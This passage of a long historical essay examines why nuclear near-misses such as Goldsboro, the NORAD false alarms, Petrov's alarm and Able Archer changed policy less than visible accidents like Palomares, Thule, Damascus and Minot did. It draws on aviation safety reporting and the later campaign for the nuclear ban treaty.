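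Sandman, a risk communication consultant, gives the example of hospital staff who make a mistake in infection control. Nobody falls ill, so they conclude that infection control is forgiving. Then a patient arrives with Ebola. Sandman calls the research "unequivocal" in showing that people are more likely to find near-misses reassuring than alarming. That is too strong, since the 2012 experiments alarmed people simply by changing what they knew about the event.

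People also differ in how readily they see vulnerability in a near-miss. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a study that recruited 298 people online and reduced 21 trial questions to a ten-question scale of this tendency. Scores on the scale helped to predict how people responded to a new disaster scenario. What an organisation concludes from an incident may therefore depend partly on who reviews it.

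All these experiments are limited because they tested individuals with invented scenarios, and the same few researchers ran most of them. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), by Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, instead used records of American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after accidents, their own or other companies', and after near-misses in which the danger was plain, but not after near-misses that gave no clear sign of serious danger. This is better evidence about organisations than the rover game, and it supports the same conclusion. *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, by Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, calls these small, unremarked failures the more common and "pernicious" kind.

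### Perrow, Sagan and the high-reliability school

Tinsley (2023) returned to the subject in *Lessons learned in blood*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Tinsley accepted that bad leadership is sometimes to blame when organisations ignore near-misses, but thought that more basic psychology also contributed. Sociologists and political scientists have given more weight to the organisation itself.

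The American sociologist Charles Perrow set out the pessimistic case in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on Three Mile Island. He argued that in some technologies the parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee, and a failure in one part spreads to the next before anyone can step in. He called a serious accident in such systems "normal", meaning it will happen sooner or later however careful people are. Extra safeguards may not help, because each adds parts that can interact with the rest.

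A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, was more hopeful. They studied air traffic control, a nuclear power operator and aircraft carrier flight decks, and found far fewer serious accidents than the danger of the work would suggest. They credited leaders who put safety first, backup systems, constant training, and junior staff with the authority to stop an operation. In an often retold story, a sailor reported losing a tool on a carrier's deck. Commanders sent airborne planes to land elsewhere while the crew searched for it, and commended the sailor in a ceremony the next day, whereas Petrov was reprimanded for leaving his diary blank.

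Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety*. He chose those forces because they had gone decades without an accidental war, which made them look like a hard case for Perrow. He found many more dangerous incidents than he thought the Berkeley school would expect, and some involved the safeguards themselves. The B-52 that crashed near Thule in 1968 had been circling there to monitor the base's warning radar, so that its crew could report whether an attack was real if the base lost contact. If one of its hydrogen bombs had exploded at the base, the explosion might have looked like an attack.

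Sagan also explained why organisations learned so little from such incidents. The causes were often unclear, so commanders could choose a flattering explanation. People who expected blame had reason to leave things out of their reports, and secrecy kept one unit from learning what had happened to another. The blog post *Sources of technology failure* (2023) describes the same incentive in civilian industry, where staff at every level gain by concealing mistakes and near-misses that someone could otherwise correct.

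La Porte objected that his group had never claimed good organisation could prevent every accident. They had described how some organisations do unusually well, which is compatible with an occasional disaster. This is fair, but it makes the dispute harder to settle. A believer in normal accidents can say after a long safe period that the accident is still to come, and if one happens, a believer in high reliability can say that the organisation was not reliable after all.

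The absence of nuclear war does little to decide between the Berkeley view and Sagan's. Even with a 1 per cent chance of accidental war every year, the world would have had a 64 per cent chance of avoiding one for 45 years. What happens after a near-miss is better evidence. It supports the Berkeley view if staff report their own errors, the correction reaches other units with the same equipment, and the fault does not recur. It supports Sagan's view if the fault recurs, reports leave out awkward facts, or managers punish the person who noticed the problem.

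American nuclear weapons work provides evidence both that organisations learn from near-misses and that they don't. Sandia acted at once on the faulty B27 bombs, and Richard Shay's dissent did not harm his career, but by 1988 SAC's official history left out Goldsboro. The weapons laboratories learned a good deal about switches, but Sagan's view that organisations often fail to learn better describes the commands that operated the weapons.

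### "Cleared for the approach"

Civil aviation had the same trouble passing on warnings, and then built a system to deal with it. In October 1974 an airline crew approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, descended to 1,800 feet while still about 25 nautical miles away, which was too early given the hilly ground below. A controller had cleared them for the approach, and the captain took this as permission to descend immediately to the altitude charted for the final stage. The crew landed safely and discovered the error when they reviewed the chart.

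The pilots reported the incident because their airline had begun a programme that January under which they could do so anonymously and without punishment. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), the official investigation of the crash that followed, describes the airline's response. The airline contacted the control tower at Dulles and came away believing that controllers would in future give the clearance closer to the airport and normally watch the flight on radar. It asked several of its pilots to read the chart, and all read it correctly. It then decided that it did not need to recommend anything to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs air traffic control, but it warned its own crews that "cleared for approach" generally left them "on their own".

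On 1 December, about six weeks after the near-miss, high crosswinds at Washington National Airport led the crew of TWA Flight 514 to divert to Dulles. A controller cleared them for the same approach when they were 44 nautical miles out, without giving a minimum altitude. "Eighteen hundred is the bottom," the captain said, and the first officer started down. The captain then noticed that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for that stretch, but he reasoned that the clearance overrode it. The Boeing 727 hit a mountainside at about 1,670 feet, and all 92 people on board died.

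The pilots had assumed that if a controller cleared them without an altitude limit, they could safely descend. The controller had assumed that they were navigating for themselves and would stay clear of the ground. About half an hour earlier, another airline's pilot had received a similar clearance, asked for the minimum altitude and landed without trouble.

Writers often describe this as a warning that never left one airline, and NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) largely does the same. Jackman (2016), in *NASA's ASRS Marking 40 Years*, quotes an earlier NASA newsletter that names the airline as United. But Linda Connell, a former head of NASA's reporting system, says in AOPA's *Safety through confidentiality* that United had told the FAA about the confusing language and that the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information". The official report is more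 reliable because investigators wrote it within a year of the crash. It records a conversation with the local tower and no formal recommendation. Connell may be remembering that conversation.

The FAA had already received a clear warning from TWA, the airline whose crew went on to make the mistake. In July 1970 TWA wrote to the agency that the ambiguity was potentially disastrous. The FAA sent its controllers a cautionary notice that December and cancelled it the following June. Its witnesses told the inquiry that they had not known pilots might misunderstand the phrase, but the NTSB did not accept this and listed the agency's failure to act among the contributing causes. More reporting might still have helped, since the October incident was a case in which a crew had nearly died, not just a worry about wording.

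### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The crash prompted changes that the near-miss had not. The FAA ordered airlines to fit equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and it changed its procedures so that controllers would give altitude limits. In May 1975 it also invited pilots and controllers to report hazards, with a limited promise not to punish them. According to Connell, it received no reports in the first six months. Reynard, another director of the NASA system, explains in the history *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that people did not trust an agency that could discipline them. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power over pilots, to collect the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976.

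Its analysts read each report, telephone the sender if they need more detail, then remove the names and send back the slip that identifies the sender. The FAA promises not to use the reports for enforcement. It may also waive the penalty for a violation if the violation was not deliberate and the pilot has had no other in the previous five years and reports it within ten days. Neither protection covers crimes or accidents. Reynard thought such a system could survive without the waiver, but not without the promise.

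He also explained that people can learn more from near-misses than from crashes because near-misses happen far more often and the pilots are alive to say what they were thinking. Reports that look trivial on their own can reveal a serious problem when analysts put them together.

In its first quarter the system received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alerts. Billings, who reported these early results for NASA, counted 108 replies, with action under way on 70. By April 2026 the system had received more than 2.3 million reports and sent out more than 8,150 alerts. NASA concedes that the number of accidents the system has prevented is "unknowable", and better cockpit warnings have also saved lives. Even so, the system is probably the best evidence for the Berkeley school, because large numbers of people now report their own errors and the lessons reach pilots at other airlines.

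Organisations can collect near-miss reports without acting on them. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. Jennifer Homendy, chair of the NTSB, said investigators had found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when helicopters and commercial aircraft had come close together there. The data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time", she said, as FlightGlobal reported. Yet one of the agency's main risk tools had not flagged a single near-collision among more than 800 incidents over three years, according to Broderick's *FAA Data Did Not Flag Midair Collision Risks Before DCA Accident*.

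Some people at the airport had seen the danger before the collision. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*, a working group formed after an airliner came within 200 feet of a helicopter and had to abandon its landing. The group recommended moving or removing the helicopter route, but the FAA did neither. In the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), investigators blamed the FAA for failing to analyse the data properly or take timely action. After the collision, the FAA closed the stretch of the route nearest the airport.

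## Was it secrecy, delay or the absence of harm?

The FAA closed a helicopter route only after 67 people died, although pilots had already reported thousands of near-collisions there. The nuclear near-misses may likewise have changed little because nobody outside the government could see any harm. Secrecy could also explain it, by hiding the danger from people who might have demanded change. Delay could too, if the news came out when there were no changes left to demand.

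Secrecy, delay and the absence of harm are hard to separate as explanations, because near-misses that leave no wreckage are easy to keep secret, and the public learns about secret events late. The table compares the four cases on Birkland's conditions for a potential focusing event.

| | Goldsboro | NORAD alarms | Petrov's alarm | Able Archer 83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it lasted days |
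| Relatively rare | Yes | Partly; smaller errors were common | Unclear | Exercise annual, Soviet air alert unusual |
| Harm, actual or possible | Three airmen killed; explosion possible | Possible only | Possible only | Possible only, and disputed |
| Harm concentrated on a place or group | Yes | No | No | No |
| Officials and public learned together | Of the crash, not the danger | Nearly, within two or three days | No | No |
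| Public learned of the danger | 1962 as a claim, 2013 from an official document | November 1979 and June 1980 | 1990s | From 1988 |
| Policy result | Faster repair of the bombs; flights continued | Repairs and new procedures | Technical fixes | Disputed influence on Reagan |

The NORAD false alarms came close to meeting the condition on publicity, but the harm from a nuclear war would not have been concentrated in one place or group. It would have killed people all over the United States and the Soviet Union, so no one town or industry had a special reason to take up the issue. People near Goldsboro had such a reason, but they did not know how much danger they had been in.

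Deaths were not enough to change policy either. In January 1964 a blizzard tore the tail off a B-52 carrying two hydrogen bombs over western Maryland, and three of its five crew died. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* (2011) describes how soldiers and marines searched the snow before a local quarry operator lifted the bombs out. SAC kept flying armed bombers, as it had after Goldsboro. Two later accidents abroad finally brought limits on the flights.

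### Palomares, 1966

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 from Seymour Johnson, the base that the Goldsboro bomber had been trying to reach, approached its tanker over Spain a little too fast. The tanker's refuelling boom struck the bomber, and its left wing broke off. Seven airmen died. Three of the bomber's four hydrogen bombs fell on land around the village of Palomares and the fourth into the Mediterranean.

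The conventional explosive in two of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the fields, as the White House's *Memorandum for President Johnson* (1966) reported the next day. The National Security Archive has since put the number at three, but the Pentagon's published list of accidents also gives two.

American officials had a policy of neither confirming nor denying that they had nuclear weapons at any place overseas, and the Spanish government had asked them to avoid the nuclear side of the story. This was difficult with more than 30 ships searching the sea and over 1,600 Air Force personnel working on the clean-up. *Nuclear Weapons Accidents Simply a Fact of Life* (2013), a post on the National Security Archive's blog Unredacted, recounts how press officers resorted to saying that "the thing that is not a bomb" was still missing. The Navy raised the bomb after 80 days, with its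 switch still on "safe". On McNamara's orders, sailors taped over the serial number before photographers took pictures.

General Franco's government refused to let nuclear-armed aircraft fly over Spain again, and told the Americans that such flights were "out of the question" for the foreseeable future. Franco was a dictator and did not need to satisfy frightened voters, but SAC needed his permission to use Spanish airspace, which gave him a power over the flights that nobody in North Carolina or Maryland had.

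The effect of Palomares on flights elsewhere is less clear. In ordinary times, SAC kept at most 12 armed bombers in the air. Air & Space Forces Magazine says that SAC had already cut the number to four before Palomares, because it had more missiles and better warning of an attack. Other histories date the cut to later in 1966 and describe it as a compromise between McNamara, who wanted to end the flights, and the Joint Chiefs, who wanted to keep them. Even if the later date is right, senior Pentagon officials had been trying to end the programme for several years before the crash. The papers filed with the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *SAC Airborne Alert Indoctrination Program* (1965) include a memorandum on the programme that their chairman sent McNamara less than six weeks before the crash.

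### Thule, 1968

On 21 January 1968 another B-52 was on watch over the warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, when seat cushions put too close to a heat source caught fire. Six of the seven crew survived. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the abandoned bomber hit the sea ice seven and a half miles from the base, and the conventional explosives in all four of its hydrogen bombs exploded.

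The Pentagon announced the next day that the aircraft had carried nuclear weapons. Greenland belonged to Denmark, which did not allow such weapons on its territory, and Danes were about to vote in a national election. Within hours the foreign minister, Tabor, said the ban covered Greenland's airspace too, and the prime minister, Jens Otto Krag, repeated this two hours later.

The American embassy urged Washington to stress that the bomber had been "diverted" to Thule and was not on a routine flight there. Nukestrat's *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland*, by the nuclear researcher Hans Kristensen, calls this a lie that became the official story. Armed bombers had been crossing Greenland at least twice a day for most of a decade, and another had circled constantly over the base.

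SAC ordered the nuclear weapons off its airborne bombers on 22 January, the day after the crash. *The Broken Arrow Project* says McNamara gave the order a few days later, but Nukestrat and Air & Space Forces Magazine both give the earlier date. There were large demonstrations in Denmark, and the Danish and American governments negotiated for four months. The Americans tried to recover the right to fly nuclear weapons over Greenland and store them there, but had to accept that both would require "prior consultations". In 1969 SAC was still routing its watch flights around Greenland's airspace, although the aircraft no longer carried nuclear weapons.

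The crash at Thule did visible harm, though its extent was harder to measure. About 700 people worked on the clean-up, and the United States shipped home 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated snow, ice and water. The National Security Archive's *The United States and Greenland* (2025) calls the crash an "environmental catastrophe", but American and Danish officials concluded at the time that the radioactivity was no hazard to people or wildlife. The measurements may not have mattered much politically, because Danes knew that there was plutonium on their ice and that their government had banned the weapons it came from.

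Denmark had less right to complain than its public knew. According to the National Security Archive's *Greenland "Green Light"*, an earlier prime minister, H. C. Hansen, had secretly gone along with American nuclear deployments in Greenland, which encouraged the Americans to expand them. The secrecy helped Krag in 1968 because he could speak for a country whose rules the Americans had apparently broken. Hansen's consent became public in 1995 and caused a new controversy in Denmark, according to Scientific American.

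Thule fits Birkland's definition well, but the crash gave officials a chance to do what some of them already wanted. A year after it, at the end of Johnson's presidency, the United States had 1,026 long-range missiles on land and 656 in submarines, according to Poole's official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1965-1968* (2012). Four bombers with four bombs each added only 16 weapons. When the Goldsboro bomber crashed in 1961, the country had perhaps a few dozen such missiles, and the airborne bombers mattered far more.

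McNamara also wanted to save money. Partly for that reason, the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* proposed keeping 43 per cent of the bomber force on alert instead of the 53 per cent that the Joint Chiefs wanted. McNamara was evidently willing to rely less on bombers even when none had crashed.

Palomares helps to show how much these other causes mattered. The accident spread plutonium on foreign soil and drew reporters from around the world, yet SAC kept flying armed bombers on other routes for two more years. By 1968 there were more missiles, and there had been a second accident. DeLeo and colleagues cite research finding that single events tend not to open policy windows; instead, they open as people accumulate experience of a problem. Both changes probably helped end the flights, but they happened together, so we cannot tell from the two crashes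 which mattered more.

### Damascus, 1980

The Titan II missile explosion near Damascus, Arkansas, is more comparable to the NORAD alarms. It happened three and a half months after the alarm of 3 June 1980, in the same election year, and the missile belonged to SAC, one of the commands that had received NORAD's false warning.

On the evening of 18 September, an airman doing maintenance in the silo dropped a heavy wrench socket. It fell about 70 feet, bounced and punctured the missile's fuel tank. The crew left the control centre as fuel vapour filled the silo, and at about three in the morning the missile exploded. The blast killed Senior Airman David Livingston, injured 21 others and threw the silo's 740-ton door into the air. The 9-megaton warhead landed near the site entrance without exploding or leaking radioactive material.

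Reporters were already outside the gate, so the Air Force could not hide the explosion, but it refused to say whether the missile had carried a warhead. Even Vice President Walter Mondale, who was in Arkansas for a party convention, had trouble getting officers to confirm that it had. The warhead was closely related to the B53 bomb, one of the four weapons that Sandia's engineers had said needed urgent attention, but the people living nearby knew nothing of the engineers' doubts.

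In October 1981 the Reagan administration announced that it would retire all the Titan IIs, and the last one left service in 1987. The accident strengthened an already strong case. The missiles had been on duty since 1963, were expensive to maintain and less accurate than newer ones, and used dangerous liquid fuel. Two airmen had died in a leak at a Kansas silo in 1978. Poole shows that McNamara was ready to start retiring the Titans in 1966, but the Joint Chiefs persuaded him to keep them. In a review after the explosion, the Air Force called the missile basically safe and recommended improvements, so the accident did not convince its operators that they had to give it up.

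Concentration of harm probably helped as well. The Titans stood in clusters of 18 silos around bases in Arkansas, Kansas and Arizona. Senator David Pryor of Arkansas, whose voters lived beside the missiles, had been asking about leaks before the explosion. A false alarm at NORAD endangered everyone, so the people at risk had no particular senator to represent them.

A fire broke out on a loaded B-52 at Grand Forks three days before the Damascus accident, but the missile the bomber carried stayed on alert until 1990. Unlike the near-miss at Grand Forks, the visible accident at Damascus led to questions about the weapon involved. The comparison isn't perfect, because the missile at Grand Forks was newer and the Air Force still wanted it.

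### Minot and Barksdale, 2007

The best evidence that a nuclear incident can change policy without hurting anyone is a mistake made at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota. On 29 August 2007, airmen there attached 12 cruise missiles to a B-52, which was to carry them to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana for disposal. All the missiles should have had dummy warheads, but six had real nuclear ones. The bomber stood overnight at Minot without the guards that nuclear weapons require, flew to Barksdale the next day and stood there for hours more. Nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours.

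The incident was frightening because the Air Force had lost track of six warheads, any of which could have destroyed a city, though an accidental nuclear explosion was very unlikely. Officers told *Military Times*, which published the story on 5 September, and the Pentagon broke its usual silence to confirm it.

The Air Force relieved several commanders that October, and dozens of airmen lost their clearance to handle nuclear weapons. In June 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates forced out both the civilian head of the Air Force, Michael Wynne, and its top general, Michael Moseley. A new organisation, Global Strike Command, took over the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles from 2009. The National Security Archive says that the incident "eventually led to" the changes in leadership, but Wynne and Moseley might have kept their jobs without other troubles. In March 2008 the Pentagon discovered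 that the Air Force had sent Taiwan fuses for nuclear missiles instead of helicopter batteries. Gates had also clashed with the two men over fighter aircraft and drones.

Minot was easier to blame on people than the NORAD alarms had been. DeLeo and colleagues point out that officials can escape blame when an event seems unforeseeable, because it then looks like chance rather than human failure. NORAD's commanders could blame a 46-cent chip, but at Minot one crew after another had skipped required checks. Gates could therefore punish people without first winning an argument about nuclear policy.

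He also did not have to give up any military capability. The new command was meant to make the Air Force take its nuclear work more seriously, and it left the country's missiles as ready to launch as before. Minot therefore led to bigger changes in who ran the weapons than the NORAD alarms did, but it did no more to change how quickly the country could use them. The Soviet Union, which a defence secretary might have feared looking weak to, also no longer existed.

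### Publicity, harm and leverage

Secrecy alone cannot explain why the near-misses changed so little. Newspapers reported the first NORAD alarm within two days, but it led only to repairs and new procedures. Publicity seems to have helped in the cases where more changed, since Palomares, Thule, Damascus and Minot all became public within about a week. But it was not always necessary, as Kennedy ordered coded locks for weapons in Europe in secret, after members of Congress had seen the problem for themselves. In the near-misses, no one outside the military command both knew of the danger and had the power to insist on a change. Such people usually learn of a danger through publicity.

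Delay is a weaker explanation than it looks. When Lapp published his account of Goldsboro in 1962, the crash was little more than a year old and armed bombers were still flying every day, yet policy did not change. He had no official document to support him. By contrast, the missiles with the W69 warhead came off alert within weeks of the newspaper stories of 1990. Late news can evidently still change policy if it is well documented and the dangerous practice continues. By the time good evidence about Goldsboro, Petrov or Able Archer came out, governments had ended the practice, fixed the fault or begun scrapping the missiles that had raised the tension.

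The absence of visible harm explains more. Damascus and the NORAD alarms happened in the same year, under the same president and during the same hostage crisis, but Damascus, which left a crater, did more to turn people against a weapon. Yet senior officials lost their jobs over Minot, which harmed no one, while the flights continued unchanged after the three deaths in Maryland. Even terrible harm may not be enough where people disagree deeply about the remedy. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of American school shootings, which get a great deal of attention but do not often change policy.

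Policy change seems to have depended as much on who suffered the harm, and what they could do about it, as on how bad the harm was. Spain could close its airspace and Denmark could insist on being consulted. Brezhnev had at least as good a reason to complain about the NORAD alarm, but the Americans needed nothing from him to run their warning system. Foreign anger therefore had the most effect when it came from an ally whose territory the United States wanted to use.

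That still leaves open whether plutonium or foreign soil made the difference in the 1960s. The crashes at Palomares and Thule both spread plutonium and happened abroad, while those at Goldsboro, at Yuba City and in Maryland did neither. A 1958 fire in a nuclear-armed bomber at the American base at Sidi Slimane, Morocco, might have helped to separate the two factors, since it contaminated foreign ground. But it drew little public notice, and in 1981 the Pentagon's list still gave its location only as an "overseas base". SAC began regular airborne alert flights later in 1958. The fire suggests that contamination abroad did not limit the bombers if few people heard about it, though the Moroccan government also had less influence in Washington than an ally in Europe.

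Official denial worked best when officials held all the evidence. The Goldsboro switches were in a laboratory, so officials could say the bombs had been safe. Outsiders could not see what officers had done at NORAD, so officials could also say there had been no chance of a mistaken response. At Palomares, they could not deny that a fleet was there. The false story that the Thule bomber had been on a diverted flight lasted for decades, but it did not keep the flights going, because Danes objected to the weapons whatever the bomber's route.

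Competing crises explain less than one might expect. North Korea seized the American spy ship *Pueblo* two days after the Thule crash, and the Tet offensive in Vietnam began a week after that. By then the bombs were already off the aircraft. The order to remove them came quickly because McNamara's officials had wanted it for years and the armed forces lost little by it. A proposal to make missiles less ready after the NORAD alarms would have needed months of public argument, at a time when Americans were hostages in Tehran and Soviet troops were in Afghanistan.

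A solution that the people in charge could accept is the candidate that appears most consistently. The Pentagon could spare four airborne bombers in 1968 and some ageing Titan missiles in 1981, and Gates could spare two officials in 2008. After the NORAD alarms, the acceptable solutions were a test centre and better software, and the government adopted both. This explanation has a weakness, because it is easy to decide afterwards that whatever a government gave up cannot have been very important to it. The Joint Chiefs had in fact resisted losing both the flights and the Titans.

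### The near-misses nobody counts

Eight cases are too few to decide between this many explanations. They also come from different decades, and historians chose them partly because of what followed. People remember Goldsboro and Petrov as ignored warnings, and Thule as the crash that ended the alert flights. A fairer test would start with every serious incident, including those that caused no harm and had no effect on policy, and then look for policy changes.

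Researchers also disagree about what needs explaining. If Miles is right that Soviet leaders never feared an attack during Able Archer, it is not surprising that the exercise led to no reform. The same applies to Petrov's alarm if Podvig is right that it could not have started a war. Goldsboro is the clearest case of a real danger with little public result, since the physical evidence shows that one switch prevented the explosion.

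The most serious gap is that historians can count only disclosed near-misses. The Pentagon's list of 32 accidents leaves out the four bombs that crews found set to "arm" in 1962, because that was not an accident under Pentagon rules. The National Security Archive notes that even Carl Carlson, working on Sandia's secret 1959 study, had to collect his accident data from "recalcitrant armed services". Soviet records are much more closed than American ones, and the Soviet Union probably had other serious false alarms besides the one for which Petrov, the duty officer, later gave interviews.

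The missing cases probably make near-misses look more influential than they are, because incidents that cause a public row get into newspapers and history books, while those that lead to nothing may stay in a file. The bias can also run the other way, because engineers sometimes fixed a fault immediately and in secret, and nobody has a reason to leak a near-miss that was handled well. The officers who talked about Minot may have done so because they did not trust the Air Force to deal with it alone. If so, people who were already worried brought about both the publicity and the reform, and disclosure may have contributed less to the reform than the order of events suggests.

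## What did late disclosure achieve?

Jones's memorandum on Goldsboro, Petrov's account of his shift and the advisory board's study of Able Archer all reached the public after the fault or crisis they described was over. But the United States and Russia still had missiles they could launch within minutes, so evidence from 1961 or 1983 could in principle still change policy. Diplomats from countries without nuclear weapons made the most use of this evidence in the humanitarian initiative, a campaign from about 2010 that argued for banning nuclear weapons because of their human consequences and the risk that they would be used.

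No near-miss started the campaign to ban nuclear weapons. In April 2010 Jakob Kellenberger, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, told diplomats in Geneva that nobody could give adequate help to the survivors of a nuclear attack. A month later the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) expressed concern about the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of nuclear weapons. The 1968 treaty commits the five nuclear-armed countries it recognises to negotiate towards disarmament, and its other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Campaigners could also follow the example of the bans on landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, which groups of governments adopted without waiting for the biggest military powers to agree.

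Norway held the first conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons in Oslo in March 2013. Delegates from 128 states discussed the effects of a nuclear explosion and the harm that nuclear tests and accidents had already done to people. Schlosser's *Command and Control* came out six months later, in the same week as the *Guardian*'s story on Goldsboro. By February 2014, when 146 states met in Nayarit, Mexico, risk had become a main theme. The Mexican chair wrote in the meeting's summary that the danger of accidental, mistaken, unauthorised or deliberate use was growing.

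### Thirteen cases

In April 2014 Chatham House published *Too Close for Comfort*, the best-known attempt to turn near-misses into evidence for diplomats. The Swiss and Austrian governments supported the project, and Austria hosted the third conference that December. The report also went before an NPT preparatory committee in New York, according to a University of Bristol press release, *Report reveals 13 'disturbing' nuclear near-misses*. Governments that wanted a debate about nuclear risk therefore helped produce the evidence for it. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but it means the campaign set out to find near-misses.

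Lewis, Williams, Pelopidas and Aghlani collected 13 cases in which misjudgement or misperception led someone to consider using nuclear weapons and nearly do so. They left out weapons accidents, which Schlosser had just covered, so Goldsboro is not on their list. The list does include the NORAD alarms of November 1979 and 3 June 1980, Petrov's alarm and Able Archer. Four of the cases come from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and the weeks after it.

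One of those four involved Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for Britain and the United States. His handlers had given him a telephone signal to use if a Soviet attack was coming. After the KGB arrested Penkovsky, someone gave the signal. Gervase Cowell, the British intelligence officer who dealt with it in Moscow, correctly judged it a fraud.

In another case, in January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American Trident missile. The radar was working properly, and Norway had sent a warning of the launch, but it never reached the operators. President Boris Yeltsin later said that he had activated his mobile nuclear command system, according to Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*. Washington and Moscow had agreed on advance notice of launches in 1988, but such notice is only useful if it reaches the radar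 operators.

Lewis and colleagues found that the probability of inadvertent nuclear use was "higher than had been widely considered", but gave no figure. In 1955, according to a passage they take from Schlosser, an Army office suggested that the country could accept a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a hydrogen bomb exploding by accident on American soil, and a 1 in 125 chance for an atomic bomb. It based these limits on the damage from earthquakes and other natural disasters. Thirteen near-misses cannot show whether the arsenals ever met such limits, because nobody knows how often each kind of near-miss would have ended in an explosion.

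The choice of cases also helped shape the result. Lewis and colleagues wanted to study human judgement, and excluded the Berlin crisis of 1961 because they thought mutual hedging had driven it rather than misperception. A list compiled this way was likely to show that prudent individuals "saved the day". The list also mixes different dangers. Lewis and colleagues give the escalation of a conflict as a cause in five of the 13 entries, including the Arab–Israeli war of 1973 and two crises between India and Pakistan. In such cases, the fear is partly that a government will choose to use its nuclear weapons, which better computers would not prevent.

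Lewis and colleagues invited other interpretations and warned that many of the cases were poorly documented. They also wrote that nobody could tell whether the risk of near-misses had increased over time, since nobody had a full count. However, the Taipei Times (2014) said the report had found that the risk of accidents "appears to be rising". Lewis and colleagues had described a rise in perceived risk, but they based it on factors such as the growing number of nuclear-armed states, not on a trend in near-misses.

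Their recommendations were modest. They wanted governments to lower alert levels so that leaders had more time to decide, which Odom had wanted in 1980. They also recommended avoiding large exercises during tense periods, involving more people in decisions, and teaching officers what nuclear weapons do. They said they did not intend to undermine current nuclear policies, but the diplomats who used their evidence wanted a much bigger change.

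### Vienna and the ban treaty

The Vienna conference of December 2014 drew 158 states, including the United States and Britain for the first time. In the conference summary, the Austrian chair attributed the risk of accidental, mistaken, unauthorised or intentional use to human error, cyber-attacks and high levels of alert. The chair called the risk unacceptable even if the probability was low, rejecting the idea behind the Army's 1955 figures, and said that the risks increase over time.

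That last statement could mean that the total danger grows the longer the weapons exist, or that the chance of a nuclear explosion in any one year is rising. The first follows from arithmetic and needs no new evidence. If the yearly chance stays at one in a thousand, the chance of at least one explosion in a century is about 9.5 per cent. The second is a factual claim, and the near-misses could not show whether it was true.

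Austria then issued its own pledge to help fill the "legal gap" that left nuclear weapons without a ban, and 127 states eventually endorsed it. The pledge described the risk of a nuclear explosion as increasing and significantly greater than people had previously assumed. Eight months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had set out to explain why the risks were "higher than previously thought". Austria had supported their work, and no other official text comes so close to their main finding, though the similarity doesn't prove that Austrian diplomats took the point from them.

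The UN General Assembly voted in 2016 to open negotiations, and 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on 7 July 2017. In its preamble, they cited the risk of a detonation "by accident, miscalculation or design" and wrote that these risks "concern the security of all humanity", a phrase they took from the Austrian pledge.

The preamble does not name Goldsboro, Petrov or any other near-miss, and the sentence could have been written without knowledge of them. In September 1961, eight months after the Goldsboro crash, President Kennedy told the UN General Assembly that humanity lived under a nuclear sword of Damocles, which accident, miscalculation or madness could bring down at any moment. Leaders had acknowledged the danger in general terms from the start. The disclosures added specific cases, which made the general warning harder to dismiss as rhetoric.

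Risk plays a smaller part in the treaty's binding articles, which forbid members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state that joins must take its weapons off operational status at once and then destroy them under a plan with deadlines. It must also report its progress to every meeting of the members, according to the text in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). But the treaty has no rules on how a nuclear-armed state outside it should design its warning system or how long its leaders should have to decide. The practical lesson of the NORAD alarms, that forces able to wait are safer from false warnings, did not become an obligation for any state that operated nuclear forces.

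The treaty's scientists have kept closer to that lesson. In 2022 the members agreed to set up a Scientific Advisory Group, whose work Lewis and Mian (2025) describe in *The Scientific Advisory Group for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. The group's *Update to the 2023 report of the Scientific Advisory Group* (2025) cites the Chatham House report, whose lead author was Lewis, as evidence that exercises with nuclear forces can lead to misinterpretation, particularly in a crisis. It suggests that members commission research on inadvertent use and consider calling for a moratorium on such exercises in regions where nuclear-armed states are in crisis.

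The scientists were also more cautious than the diplomats. They repeated an earlier judgement that the available data are "insufficient to provide meaningful estimates" of the risk of nuclear use in an actual conflict. When they wrote that perceived risk had risen, they relied on recent events, citing reports that in late 2022 American intelligence agencies had put the chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon in Ukraine at 50 per cent or higher. A false alarm from 1980 caused little worry by comparison.

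### Luck and control

Benoît Pelopidas, a French political scientist who co-wrote the Chatham House report, has tried to explain why near-misses do so little to shake confidence in nuclear weapons. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), he argues that overconfidence in the control of these weapons is itself a danger and that security scholars should take luck seriously. On this view, a crisis that ended without a nuclear explosion was not necessarily managed well.

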